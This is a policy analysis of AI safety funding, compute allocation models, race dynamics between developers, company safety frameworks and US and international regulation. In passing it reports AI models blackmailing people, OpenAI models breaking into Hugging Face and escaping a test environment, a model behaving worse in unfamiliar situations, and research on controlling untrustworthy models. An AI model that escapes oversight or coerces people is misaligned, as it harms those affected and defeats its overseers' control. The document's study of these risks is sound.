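Private funding for AI safety is growing quickly. Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), the largest philanthropic funder, reports in *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* that it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and the training of newcomers in 2024, and $351 million in 2025. It expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. Its biosecurity grants also grew, from $30 million in 2024 to more than $150 million by September 2026, so it did not fund the growth in AI safety by cutting biosecurity.

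Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) compares the main private funders. Its figures are partly guesses, and its 2025 total for Coefficient Giving is higher because it includes more kinds of grant.

| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Some of what it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1 billion | Technical research, policy, training |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million | Defences against biological and computer attacks, model safety |
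| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million | Projects it recommends to major donors, and its own Frontier AI Fund |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million | Preventing misuse, cooperation between AI systems |
| Astralis Foundation | not given | $100 million | International cooperation, especially in Asia |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $64 million | Many projects, including efforts to restrict AI |

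Including the smaller funders, the bulletin's figures add up to roughly $570 million in 2025 and $1.85 billion in 2026, although some money appears twice because funders give to one another.

The division of funding between topics is harder to establish. *A genealogy of AI safety*, a dataset of events from 2005 to June 2026, shows governance grants rising from $0.4 million in 2018 to $18.4 million in 2023, when technical safety received $24.6 million. But public records leave out a lot. Manifund found that Coefficient Giving's database did not list its largest AI safety grant, $160 million for a new alignment organisation, Resolution.

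People are scarcer than money. Coefficient Giving says there are more promising projects than people to work on them. It approved $10 million for one institute only 12 days after first speaking with the founder. The institute will encourage top mathematicians to work on AI safety. By rough estimates, 600 people worked full time on technical AI safety in 2025 and 500 on policy and other non-technical work, up from 300 and 100 in 2022. Non-technical work grew faster than technical research, though it might have grown faster still if fewer people had joined AI laboratories.

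### When one project displaces another

The best support for the complaint about crowding out is the shortage of people. Coefficient Giving thinks many people, especially staff at frontier AI companies, could do more good by starting their own projects, and it has begun a programme to find and fund them. But some of those projects will also study current models, so its advice is mostly about where people work, and much less about whether they should study today's AI.

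Projects can also compete for the same funder. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* invited applications for work on policy, law and international coordination, so a grant for alignment research could in principle displace one for treaty design. Coefficient Giving also says that it turns down good proposals to concentrate on its most important ones. But it says that staff time, rather than money, is the main limit on what it can achieve. A $160 million grant need not take 16 times as long to investigate as a $10 million one, so large alignment grants may displace less other work than their size suggests.

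Politicians may be interested in AI only briefly, after an accident or an election. If they use that time to pass a law on the leading companies' chatbots, they may feel that they have dealt with AI. The two kinds of work compete much less if one law can serve both.

Much safety work on current models uses money that nobody could redirect to treaties or vaccines. A company pays for better filters from its product budget because customers and regulators expect them. If it cut that budget, it would probably spend the savings on more capable models or return them to investors. Charitable money is not fully interchangeable either. Jaan Tallinn, who used his own money to start the Survival and Flourishing Fund's giving programme, supports speed limits and off-switches for AI. The OpenAI Foundation, which owns a large stake in OpenAI, is less likely to fund those.

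The two kinds of work sometimes help each other. Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to control untrustworthy models, will receive more than $70 million from Coefficient Giving over two years. Its chief scientist, Ryan Greenblatt, helped investigate the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models. Officials who want to regulate such systems need investigators who understand them, and people learn to understand them by working on current models.

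### What public money adds

Since companies pay for some safety work anyway, public money usually adds more where they would not. Guest and colleagues give three reasons why companies neglect work on large-scale risks:

- A company that spends more on reducing these risks has less to spend on competing with its rivals.
- Progress on usefulness is easier to see. Users notice a better answer immediately, but nobody notices that a rare disaster has become rarer.
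- A company may bear only part of the cost of a catastrophe.

For example, a government could spend $10 million on research to make chatbots follow instructions better. If companies would otherwise have spent $8 million on the same research, the grant adds only $2 million of new work and leaves them $8 million to spend as they like, perhaps on stronger models. The government could instead fund research on "model organisms", models that researchers deliberately give dangerous faults to study them. If companies would have spent only $1 million on this, the grant adds $9 million of new work. The first grant is better only if each dollar of new work on following instructions reduces risk more than 4.5 times as much as each dollar of new work on model organisms.

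Guest and colleagues also suggest work on making AI honest, stopping it from seeking more power than it needs, and detecting unusual behaviour. They do not want public funders to support only these topics, partly because their own reviewers disagreed about the examples. The best projects may also have enough money already. Companies' priorities change too. Anthropic has since paid for detailed research on why its models blackmail people, so a 2023 list of neglected topics needs checking before anyone relies on it.

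A public AI safety programme can also end up paying for more capable AI. Safety and capabilities research need similar skills and equipment, and researchers can describe capabilities work as safety work in grant applications. Guest and colleagues think this is especially likely when a large programme defines safety vaguely.

Governments and companies sometimes fund alignment research together. The UK AI Security Institute leads the Alignment Project, a fund of over £27 million whose backers include Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft. Brooks (2026), in *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*, reports that four Canadian projects joined the Alignment Project in February and will receive up to $165,000 a year each. The companies' contributions show that they value such research, but the public money adds little if they would have paid for all of it without the governments, and the contributions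 don't show whether they would have.

### When to do safety research

Inside an AI company, safety research competes for computing power with customers and with research on stronger models. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models how a company divides that power over an 18-month period, which begins when AI can automate programming and ends when it outperforms top human experts. In the baseline, the company gives 50 percent to making AI more capable, 5 percent to safety research and 45 percent to customers, and the chance that people permanently lose control of AI during the period is 75 percent.

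Safety research builds up knowledge that makes every later stage less dangerous. In Gan's model, the *hazard* is the monthly chance of a catastrophe if none has happened yet. It equals the danger from the technology multiplied by e<sup>−S</sup>, where S is the amount of safety knowledge. With 5 percent of computing power going to safety, S grows by about 0.086 a month, or 1.03 a year. Since e<sup>−1.03</sup> is about 0.36, the later hazard is about 36 percent of what it would have been without that year's knowledge.

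The company can do more safety research by giving customers less computing power. If it raises safety's share of computing power to 14.8 percent for the whole period, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 58 percent. If it instead does more of the extra research early, the chance falls to 51 percent. In that case, safety's share starts at more than a third and is back to 5 percent by the time AI is halfway to its final ability.

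Under both plans, customers lose the equivalent of about two months of service, and neither plan slows AI development. Early research does more good because its results protect against more of the danger still to come. Customers also lose less when the company takes computing power from them early, while its models are weaker.

Gan's results concern one company's own systems, but the formula can also show what happens when a less careful developer builds a dangerous system after a careful one has done a year of safety research at the baseline share. The table assumes the research is finished before the danger begins.

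| Share of the knowledge that carries over | Later hazard is multiplied by | Risk if it would have been 75% | Risk if it would have been 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.36 | 39% | 10% |
| Half | 0.60 | 56% | 16% |
| None | 1 | 75% | 25% |

If half the knowledge carries over, the benefit is roughly half as large. If none carries over, the year of research protects people only from the careful developer's own systems. Knowledge may also become less useful as a company's own models improve. Gan tests a case in which early knowledge loses half its protective effect by the end of the period. In that case, a plan that keeps safety's share at 14.5 percent leaves a 77 percent chance of catastrophe, compared with 58 percent if the knowledge keeps its value.

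The inputs to all these calculations are assumptions. Gan took several, including the 18 months and the 75 percent, from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The group also judged that stricter safety rules could lower the risk to 40 percent. Gan treated this as the effect of a 12-month pause and chose the productivity of safety research to match. The factor of 0.36 is therefore based on a judgment about how much a year of safety research would lower the risk, which nobody has measured. The factor would be about 0.25 if the pause lowered the risk to 30 percent, and about 0.49 if it lowered the risk only to 50 percent.

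The benefit also depends on the starting risk. The early plan lowers a 25 percent chance of catastrophe to 14 percent. Surveys that Gan cites give median estimates of only 5 to 10 percent. Starting from 10 percent, the same approach lowers the risk to 5.3 percent, a larger cut in proportion but a much smaller one in percentage points.

Christiano expects most useful safety research to happen when AI is close to being dangerous, which seems to favour waiting. Gan's model allows for research becoming more productive as AI improves. But it could make sense for safety's share to rise relative to customers' only if research productivity more than tripled over the 18 months.

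Gan also asks whether the computing power should come from customers or from research on stronger AI systems. The answer depends partly on how much the company already spends on that research. In the first half of 2026, at least 73 percent of Anthropic's spending on computing power went to uses other than serving paying customers. On those figures, slowing work on capabilities is the better choice in the model. However, the model accounts for competition only by capping any delay at 12 months, and it leaves out how rivals would respond. Open-weight developers have recently been four to seven months behind in hacking ability, so a careful company could lose its lead well before a delay reached 12 months.

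### Choosing the next project

A funder can compare projects by estimating how much risk each would remove per extra dollar. The funder first estimates how much safer the project would make the models it studies, then adds any reduction in the risk from other developers, counting only work likely to reach them or to protect people from their models. The funder multiplies this total by the share of the work that would not happen without the grant, then subtracts any harm the project might do.

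The table applies this to three imaginary projects that cost $10 million each and do no harm. Risk is in hundredths of a percentage point.

| Project | Risk removed from one company's models | Risk removed elsewhere | Share that would not happen anyway | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better filters for one chatbot | 20 | 0 | 20% | 4 |
| A published study of why models misbehave | 10 | 30 | 70% | 28 |
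| Screening of DNA orders | 5 | 35 | 60% | 24 |

The study's figure of 30 assumes that the study could remove 100 units of risk from other developers' models if they used all of it, and that 30 percent of that reduction carries over. If only 10 percent carries over, the study's result falls from 28 to 14, and screening DNA orders becomes the better choice. The two options are equal at about 24 percent. A funder who is unsure about carry-over could therefore support both, or first pay for a small test of whether other developers can use the study's methods.

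The estimates should measure how much good additional money would do, not how much good the whole field does. Alignment research may have done more good than anything else so far and still be a poor use of another $10 million if its best teams already have all the money they can spend.

A researcher can make the same comparison with a year of work instead of a sum of money. If a careful company would otherwise hire somebody almost as good, the researcher who joins it adds only the difference between their work. If the post would otherwise stay empty, the researcher adds much more. Qualified people are so scarce that the post is quite likely to stay empty, but a job in treaty verification or biosecurity is just as likely to stay empty if the researcher turns it down.

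## Which rules can reach less careful developers

A year spent on a new law or on treaty verification does more good than a year spent on current models only if the law or treaty would change what less careful developers do. That is hard because the companies American lawmakers can most easily regulate include the ones that already take the most care. A company can also restrain itself without a law, but its competitors may take advantage of that.

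### Why one company's restraint achieves little

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman model the problem as a race between several teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed level of skill and chooses a level of care between 0 and 1, which is also the chance that its AI will be safe if it wins. Care slows a team down, so the team with the highest skill minus care wins. If the winner's AI is unsafe, everybody gets nothing.

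The model also includes *enmity*, which is how much a team minds losing to another team's safe AI. At 0 the team doesn't mind, and at 1 it considers losing as bad as a disaster. If all the teams know one another's skill, the leader's level of care equals its lead in skill divided by the enmity, capped at 1. With a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 0.5, the leader's care is 0.6, which leaves a 40 percent chance of disaster. If the leader took any more care, the second team would do better by cutting its own care and overtaking. With a lead of 0.1 and the same enmity, the leader's care falls to 0.2 and the chance of disaster rises to 80 percent.

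In this model, whichever team leads cuts corners because a rival is close behind, not because it is careless by nature. More teams or more enmity between them can increase the danger. Surprisingly, so can more information, because a team that knows exactly how close its rivals are also knows how much caution would lose it the lead.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) quantifies a similar race between three companies. The model covers the same period as Gan's work on computing power, from AI that automates programming to AI that outperforms top human experts. Each company gives 5 percent of its computing power to safety research and decides how much to spend on making AI more capable. A catastrophe at any company ruins all three. The "best common rule" below is the one most valuable to the three companies together.

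| What the companies do | Length of the period in months | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| All three race | 18 | 75.0% |
| All slow down by about 4 months | 22 | 65.9% |
| One slows down as much as the best common rule would require | 69 for that company, about 20 for the others | 57% |
| All slow down by 12 months | 30 | 47% |
| All follow the best common rule | 69 | 5.8% |

When only one company restrains itself, the danger falls by just 27 percent as much as it would if the same restraint bound all three companies. A company competing without a common rule counts only its own share of the danger it adds, and each month of delay lowers its chance of winning the market. It will therefore delay another month only if doing so reduces the danger about 33 times as much as a common rule would require.

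Requiring more safety research without limiting speed helps, but the companies undo part of the benefit by putting more computing power into capabilities. If all three have to give 25 percent of their computing power to safety, they raise the share for capabilities from 50 to 75 percent, and the risk still falls from 75.0 to 53.6 percent. If they also coordinate their pace, the risk falls to 4.1 percent.

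Nearly all of that second reduction comes from the slower pace, since a common rule already lowers the risk to 5.8 percent with the original amount of safety research. But the slowdown adds more than four years, and the model has no competitors outside the agreement. If outsiders were four months behind, the short end of their recent lag in hacking ability, the leaders could slow down by only that much before outsiders caught up, and the risk would fall to 65.9 percent. Doubling safety research to 10 percent while the companies kept racing would lower it to 67.5 percent. So when less careful developers are close behind, a pact among the leaders is little better in the model than more safety research.

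All these figures depend on assumed inputs. The 18 months and the 75 percent are the same assumptions as in Gan's work on computing power. Gan also set the strength of commercial competition so that racing companies would choose to spend half their computing power on capabilities, so the model is not evidence that real companies race this hard. If racing carries a 25 percent risk, a common rule lowers it to 3.8 percent. If the risk from racing is below about 12 percent, the assumed race doesn't occur in the model at any strength of competition.

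Gan also finds that the companies would slow to the coordinated pace if each immediately published its discoveries about capabilities, because none could then get ahead. Real open releases are delayed and incomplete, and foreign rivals can read them too. Information may also help companies that are trying to slow down together. Gan cites a 2026 model by Fudenberg and Koh in which hidden abilities make a slower pace harder to sustain. The finding by Armstrong and his colleagues is therefore a weak argument against outside inspection.

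### How people behave in a simulated race

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, July 2026) reported how 338 people behaved in a two-player game. In each round, a player chose Safe, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half steps and gave a larger immediate payoff. Each Unsafe choice also raised the player's chance of a setback if they won or tied, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the group. The game lasted at least five rounds, and each later round had a 20 percent chance of being the last.

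The researchers had expected people to play more safely when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, and had expected people's general attitude to risk to predict their choices. The data supported neither expectation. Players often chose Unsafe even when it could give them a 90 percent chance of a setback.

The researchers then looked for other patterns, and the clearest was that players reacted to their opponent's last choice. Among players who were level and had just chosen Safe, the odds of switching to Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the opponent had just chosen Unsafe. The evidence for the effect in the paper's title is weaker. After a round in which both had chosen Safe, players who were further ahead were less likely to choose Unsafe, but this result was barely significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. For players who had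 just chosen Unsafe against a Safe opponent, the estimate was slightly in the opposite direction.

This result is exploratory and needs to be replicated. The players weren't running companies, and each risked only their own winnings, whereas an AI catastrophe would also hurt people who took no risks. Still, the experiment is some evidence that one careless competitor makes others less careful.

### Safety policies that depend on rivals

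Two leading companies have written this reaction into their safety policies. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which sets the safeguards that dangerous models need, says "we may adjust our requirements" if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

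That wording dates from April 2025, and Fortune (2025) reported criticism of it at the time. In August 2026, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* reported that OpenAI was rewriting the framework. In September OpenAI was still applying the 2025 version to its new model Astra, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*.

Anthropic's policy separates what the company will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. In version 3.0, Anthropic says it "cannot unilaterally and unconditionally commit" to the industry-wide measures. Instead, it makes "competitor-contingent commitments", which apply when it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. These include the promises, described earlier, to delay a model.

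OpenAI's safeguards are strict by default, but the company can loosen them if a rival is careless. Anthropic's promises about the industry-wide measures start out weak and can become stronger if its rivals are careful. Each company judges for itself whether its rivals have met the condition.

There is a reasonable case for such clauses. If anyone can already download a model that helps with a certain attack, another company's refusal to help prevents few attacks, while its strict filters still inconvenience honest users. A company that kept every safeguard might lose customers to the careless rival and have less influence over how the industry develops. Stating the exception in advance is also more honest than abandoning a promise under pressure. GovAI describes Anthropic's main justification as a collective action problem, since the level of risk depends on what all frontier developers do.

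But the clauses let the least careful company lower everyone else's standards. Suppose one company releases a model with very weak safeguards. A second relaxes its own to slightly above that level, and a third relaxes to slightly above the second. The second and third can both still say that they are more protective than a competitor. Each may also judge correctly that its own change adds little risk, perhaps one percentage point, but five such changes together add almost five. Commercial pressure also gives a company a reason to find that its rivals' safeguards are not comparable to its own.

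So far OpenAI has not obviously taken this path. When it decided that Astra had reached the company's highest danger level for hacking, it announced stronger safeguards, even though Z.ai had already launched GLM-5.3. This was an easy case because Astra was well ahead of GLM-5.3 in Irregular's tests, and the choice will be harder when a careless rival releases an equally dangerous system.

### Whom each rule would reach

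A law that binds every competitor would remove the excuse these clauses provide. How much a rule lowers the total risk depends on which developers it covers. In the earlier example of one careful developer and four careless ones, the total risk is 35.0 percent. A rule that halves the risk from each developer it covers would lower that total to 34.7 percent if it covers only the careful developer, to 27.3 percent if it also covers two of the careless ones, and to 19.0 percent if it covers all five.

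The table compares the main rules in force or under discussion at the end of 2026.

| Rule | Careful American developers | Less careful American developers | Foreign developers | Models already downloaded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | Those that signed | Those that signed, including Meta and xAI | No | No |
| Amodei's proposals | Yes | Large ones | Indirectly, through limits on chips and copying | No |
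| State laws and the EU's AI Act | Large ones | Large ones | Those that offer models there | Hardly |
| House chairmen's recommendations | No | No | They would lose some American customers | Only in federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure |
| Export controls on chips | No | No | Yes, by slowing them down | No |
| US ban on superintelligence | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| International agreement | Yes | Yes | If their governments join and comply | No |

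### Rules for American companies

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI in general. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists the accord's four layers of protection: internal controls that monitor models' abilities and alignment, a team that checks those controls, an outside auditor, and an independent committee of the board.

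The Accord covers some less careful companies, including Meta and xAI, which both had grades in the D range in the *AI Safety Index*. But it creates no legal duties, and Trump called it only "morally binding". The heads of Microsoft and AMD attended the meeting without signing, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Gan points out that the Accord has no penalties, sets no limit on speed and does not require companies to publish their audits. A company could still race while following it in full, and would lose little except reputation if it ignored the Accord.

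The government also has a voluntary framework for reviewing frontier systems, which supports an executive order from June. It had not released the framework by 9 September, when ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) urged it to. Without the text, outsiders can't tell whether the reviews would catch a careless company.

Amodei welcomed the Accord but argued that the public could be in danger if even one company backed out of its voluntary commitments, as InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports. His November essay proposes a federal law with five parts:

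- Companies would have to assess the risks before they train a new model or use it internally.
- Government agencies or licensed auditors would test models and check how well companies protect the weights, for example with simulated break-ins.
- Independent evaluators would work inside each company with nearly the same access as employees.
- A company would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help develop its successors.
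- The government could block models whose abilities passed certain thresholds without matching improvements in safety.

Anthropic has begun to do some of this voluntarily. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company will try a 14-day wait and has delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. OpenAI has taken a similar step with its next flagship model, according to *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic’s internal safety efforts* (Deutscher, 2026).

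A law like this would bind large American companies whether or not they cared about safety, but it would probably leave out small ones. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, the regulatory framework Anthropic published in June covers only developers that train models with more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. A start-up that removed the safeguards from another developer's open-weight model would meet none of these conditions. Anthropic suggests reviewing the thresholds every year and eventually basing them on what models can do, because the computing power needed for a dangerous model will probably fall.

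Regulators still have good reasons to start with large companies. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that rules for particular models soon go out of date, and that much of a system's danger now comes from the software around the model and the computing power that runs it. They would therefore regulate the company as a whole, as governments do with banks and insurers. This would make it harder for a large careless company to avoid the rules by changing how it builds its models, but it would do nothing about small careless companies.

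Mowshowitz agrees with much of Amodei's plan but doubts that it would constrain companies effectively. Mowshowitz thinks it's hard to specify a risk report that xAI, Meta or Anthropic couldn't game if they wanted to, and notes that Anthropic has one safety framework for California's law and another that it actually works from. Evaluators inside the company could help, but Mowshowitz says companies have so far not given them full employee-like access, partly to protect trade secrets.

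California's SB 53 already requires large developers to disclose how they manage catastrophic risks, and New York's RAISE Act will do so from January 2027. The European Union's AI Act goes further and covers any company that offers a powerful general-purpose model in the EU, wherever the company is based, so it can reach a Chinese developer that wants European customers. These laws cover less of what companies do with models before release. The document OpenAI wrote to comply with the Californian and European rules applies to released models, and to internal use only in some cases. The model that broke out of OpenAI's test environment had not been released, so Amodei's proposal to cover training and internal use would close an important gap.

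The state laws may not last. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) mentions a December 2025 order meant to protect AI companies from differing state rules. Amodei wants any federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed. Such a law may have better prospects in January, when Democrats take control of both houses of Congress, but Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, says the White House may be unreceptive.

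A much stricter bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would permanently outlaw superintelligent AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. Reason reported in November that the bill would also cover systems with certain "precursor" traits and pause advanced development. The ban would apply to careful and careless companies alike, so nobody would have to judge which is which. But it wouldn't bind developers abroad, which is partly why Amodei opposes a pause. Mowshowitz thinks America's lead is larger than Amodei suggests, and wants him to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included every relevant country.

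### Developers abroad

American rules that slow only American companies give everyone else time to catch up. Suppose the leaders produce a new generation of models every six months, and a 90-day wait adds three months to each generation. A rival that is six months behind and keeps to a six-month schedule would catch up after two generations. Catching up would take longer if the rival depended on copying the leaders' models, since the wait would then slow the rival too.

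Amodei proposes slowing foreign developers as well. He wants to stop shipments of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, end Chinese companies' remote use of foreign data centres and prevent unauthorised distillation. This would widen American companies' lead and give them room to be more careful. In the model by Armstrong and his colleagues, the leading team takes more care when its lead is larger, which supports that reasoning. But a real company might use a larger lead to get further ahead.

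The United States already has far more computing power than China. In ChinaTalk's *The Lithography Lever*, an October 2026 interview, Aqib Zakaria estimates that China has the equivalent of about one million Nvidia H100s in chips of its own design and can access almost another million remotely. The United States has more than 30 million. Chinese developers have still stayed within months of the frontier, so a more than tenfold advantage in chips has produced a much smaller lead than one might expect.

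The advantage may also shrink. In the same interview, Nick Brown says that each year China has been importing about 90 immersion lithography machines, which print the fine circuits on chips. At that rate, it could approach the United States in making AI chips within a decade. The proposed MATCH Act would write existing controls on such equipment into law, so no president could drop them alone. According to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*, the bill would also press the Netherlands and Japan to apply equally strict controls within 150 days and stop their companies from servicing machines in advanced Chinese factories.

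The Trump administration has sometimes moved in the other direction. In January 2026 it began to consider sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China case by case, after years of presuming that it would refuse them. *Technology Restrictions Have Become a Central Instrument of Economic Statecraft* (Esposito and Sergi, 2026) reports that Chinese companies had ordered more than two million of the chips, although Beijing was reluctant to approve the purchases. A bill called the AI Overwatch Act would let Congress block such sales and would forbid sales of more powerful chips. NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* points out that China can retaliate by restricting rare earths, which American weapons makers need, and that it supplies many components for American data centres.

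Export controls affect a careful Chinese company as much as a careless one, and they make neither company's models safer. They delay development, which is useful if somebody uses the time to work on defences or safety research.

An international agreement is the only instrument in the table that could directly limit how foreign developers build AI in their own countries. Amodei's September plan ends with such an agreement, and Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* summarises his reasoning that democracies cannot control the pace of AI development alone. Yudkowsky and Soares want a treaty for the same reason, though they would use it to stop development rather than slow it. Neither plan explains how to persuade a government to join if it thinks it is about to catch up. Chip controls could give China a reason to negotiate, or they could convince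 it that the United States only wants to stay ahead.

### Models that people already have

No rule for developers can recall weights that people have downloaded. In November 2026, the Republican chairs of two House committees proposed limiting the use of Chinese open-weight models instead. Their report, as described by The Record, found that American companies including Airbnb and DoorDash were adopting the models because they were cheap, worked well and were easy to customise. The chairs warned that removing the models later would take years. They recommended barring these models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and building up American open models as an alternative.

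This could protect a power company from relying on a model that attackers can easily hijack with hidden instructions. Chinese developers would also lose some customers, which might encourage them to make their models more secure. But it would not deter a criminal from using GLM-5.3 to break into that power company, because the criminal has no federal contract to lose. American open-weight models would not solve this problem either, because anyone could remove their safeguards too.

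The government can act much faster against a model that still runs on its developer's servers. The export-control ban of June 2026 took Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 offline within days of its release. According to ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod*, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a private letter restricting foreigners' access to the model, apparently because of worries about a way around its safeguards. This is the strongest power the government has shown over a released model, and it works only if the developer has kept control of the weights. A similar letter could not have taken GLM-5.2 out of circulation, because its weights were already public. The last good chance to regulate an open-weight model is therefore just before its release.

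### What the rules need from safety research

Many of these rules would let companies build stronger models if the models were safe enough, so regulators need a way to tell whether they are. Amodei would have the government compare a model's abilities with its safeguards. OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, wrote that companies should have to show "that sufficient safeguards are in place" before passing each new threshold. Researchers who work on current models develop the safety tests and find out where they fail. An inspector who relied on the blackmail test would have passed Claude Sonnet 4.5, which behaved much worse in unfamiliar situations.

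Lawmakers also borrow standards from companies that have tried them. OpenAI's compliance document draws on the idea of responsible scaling policies, which the evaluator METR first proposed. Karnofsky argued that governments, instead of writing detailed rules too early, could encourage companies to keep revising their practices. But a law based on companies' practices may also adopt their weaknesses. If no leading company promises to stop when its rivals don't, a law modelled on their policies probably won't require them to.

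Safety research can also show lawmakers what a requirement would cost. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20 percent in computing overhead. In the earlier example of the safety tax, none of the four developers would voluntarily accept a cost above 10 percent. A law could make American companies pay the 20 percent, but competitors it didn't cover would save that money. Research that cut the overhead to 2 percent would make the law easier to pass and give those competitors less reason to skip the monitoring.

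Other rules need little of this work. Customs officials can stop a shipment of chips without knowing how to align a model. A government can bar Chinese software from its contracts without testing it, although official assessments such as CAISI's help to identify the risks. A ban on all training above a certain amount of computing power would need inspectors who can find data centres and count chips. If the ban instead covered systems with dangerous traits, the inspectors would need tests for those traits, but they would not need a method for making such systems safe.

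The same choice arises in an international agreement. Inspectors could check a cap on computing power by counting chips and measuring electricity use. Allowing stronger models once they were safe would require a safety test that American and Chinese officials both trusted, and nobody yet has one for systems more capable than people.
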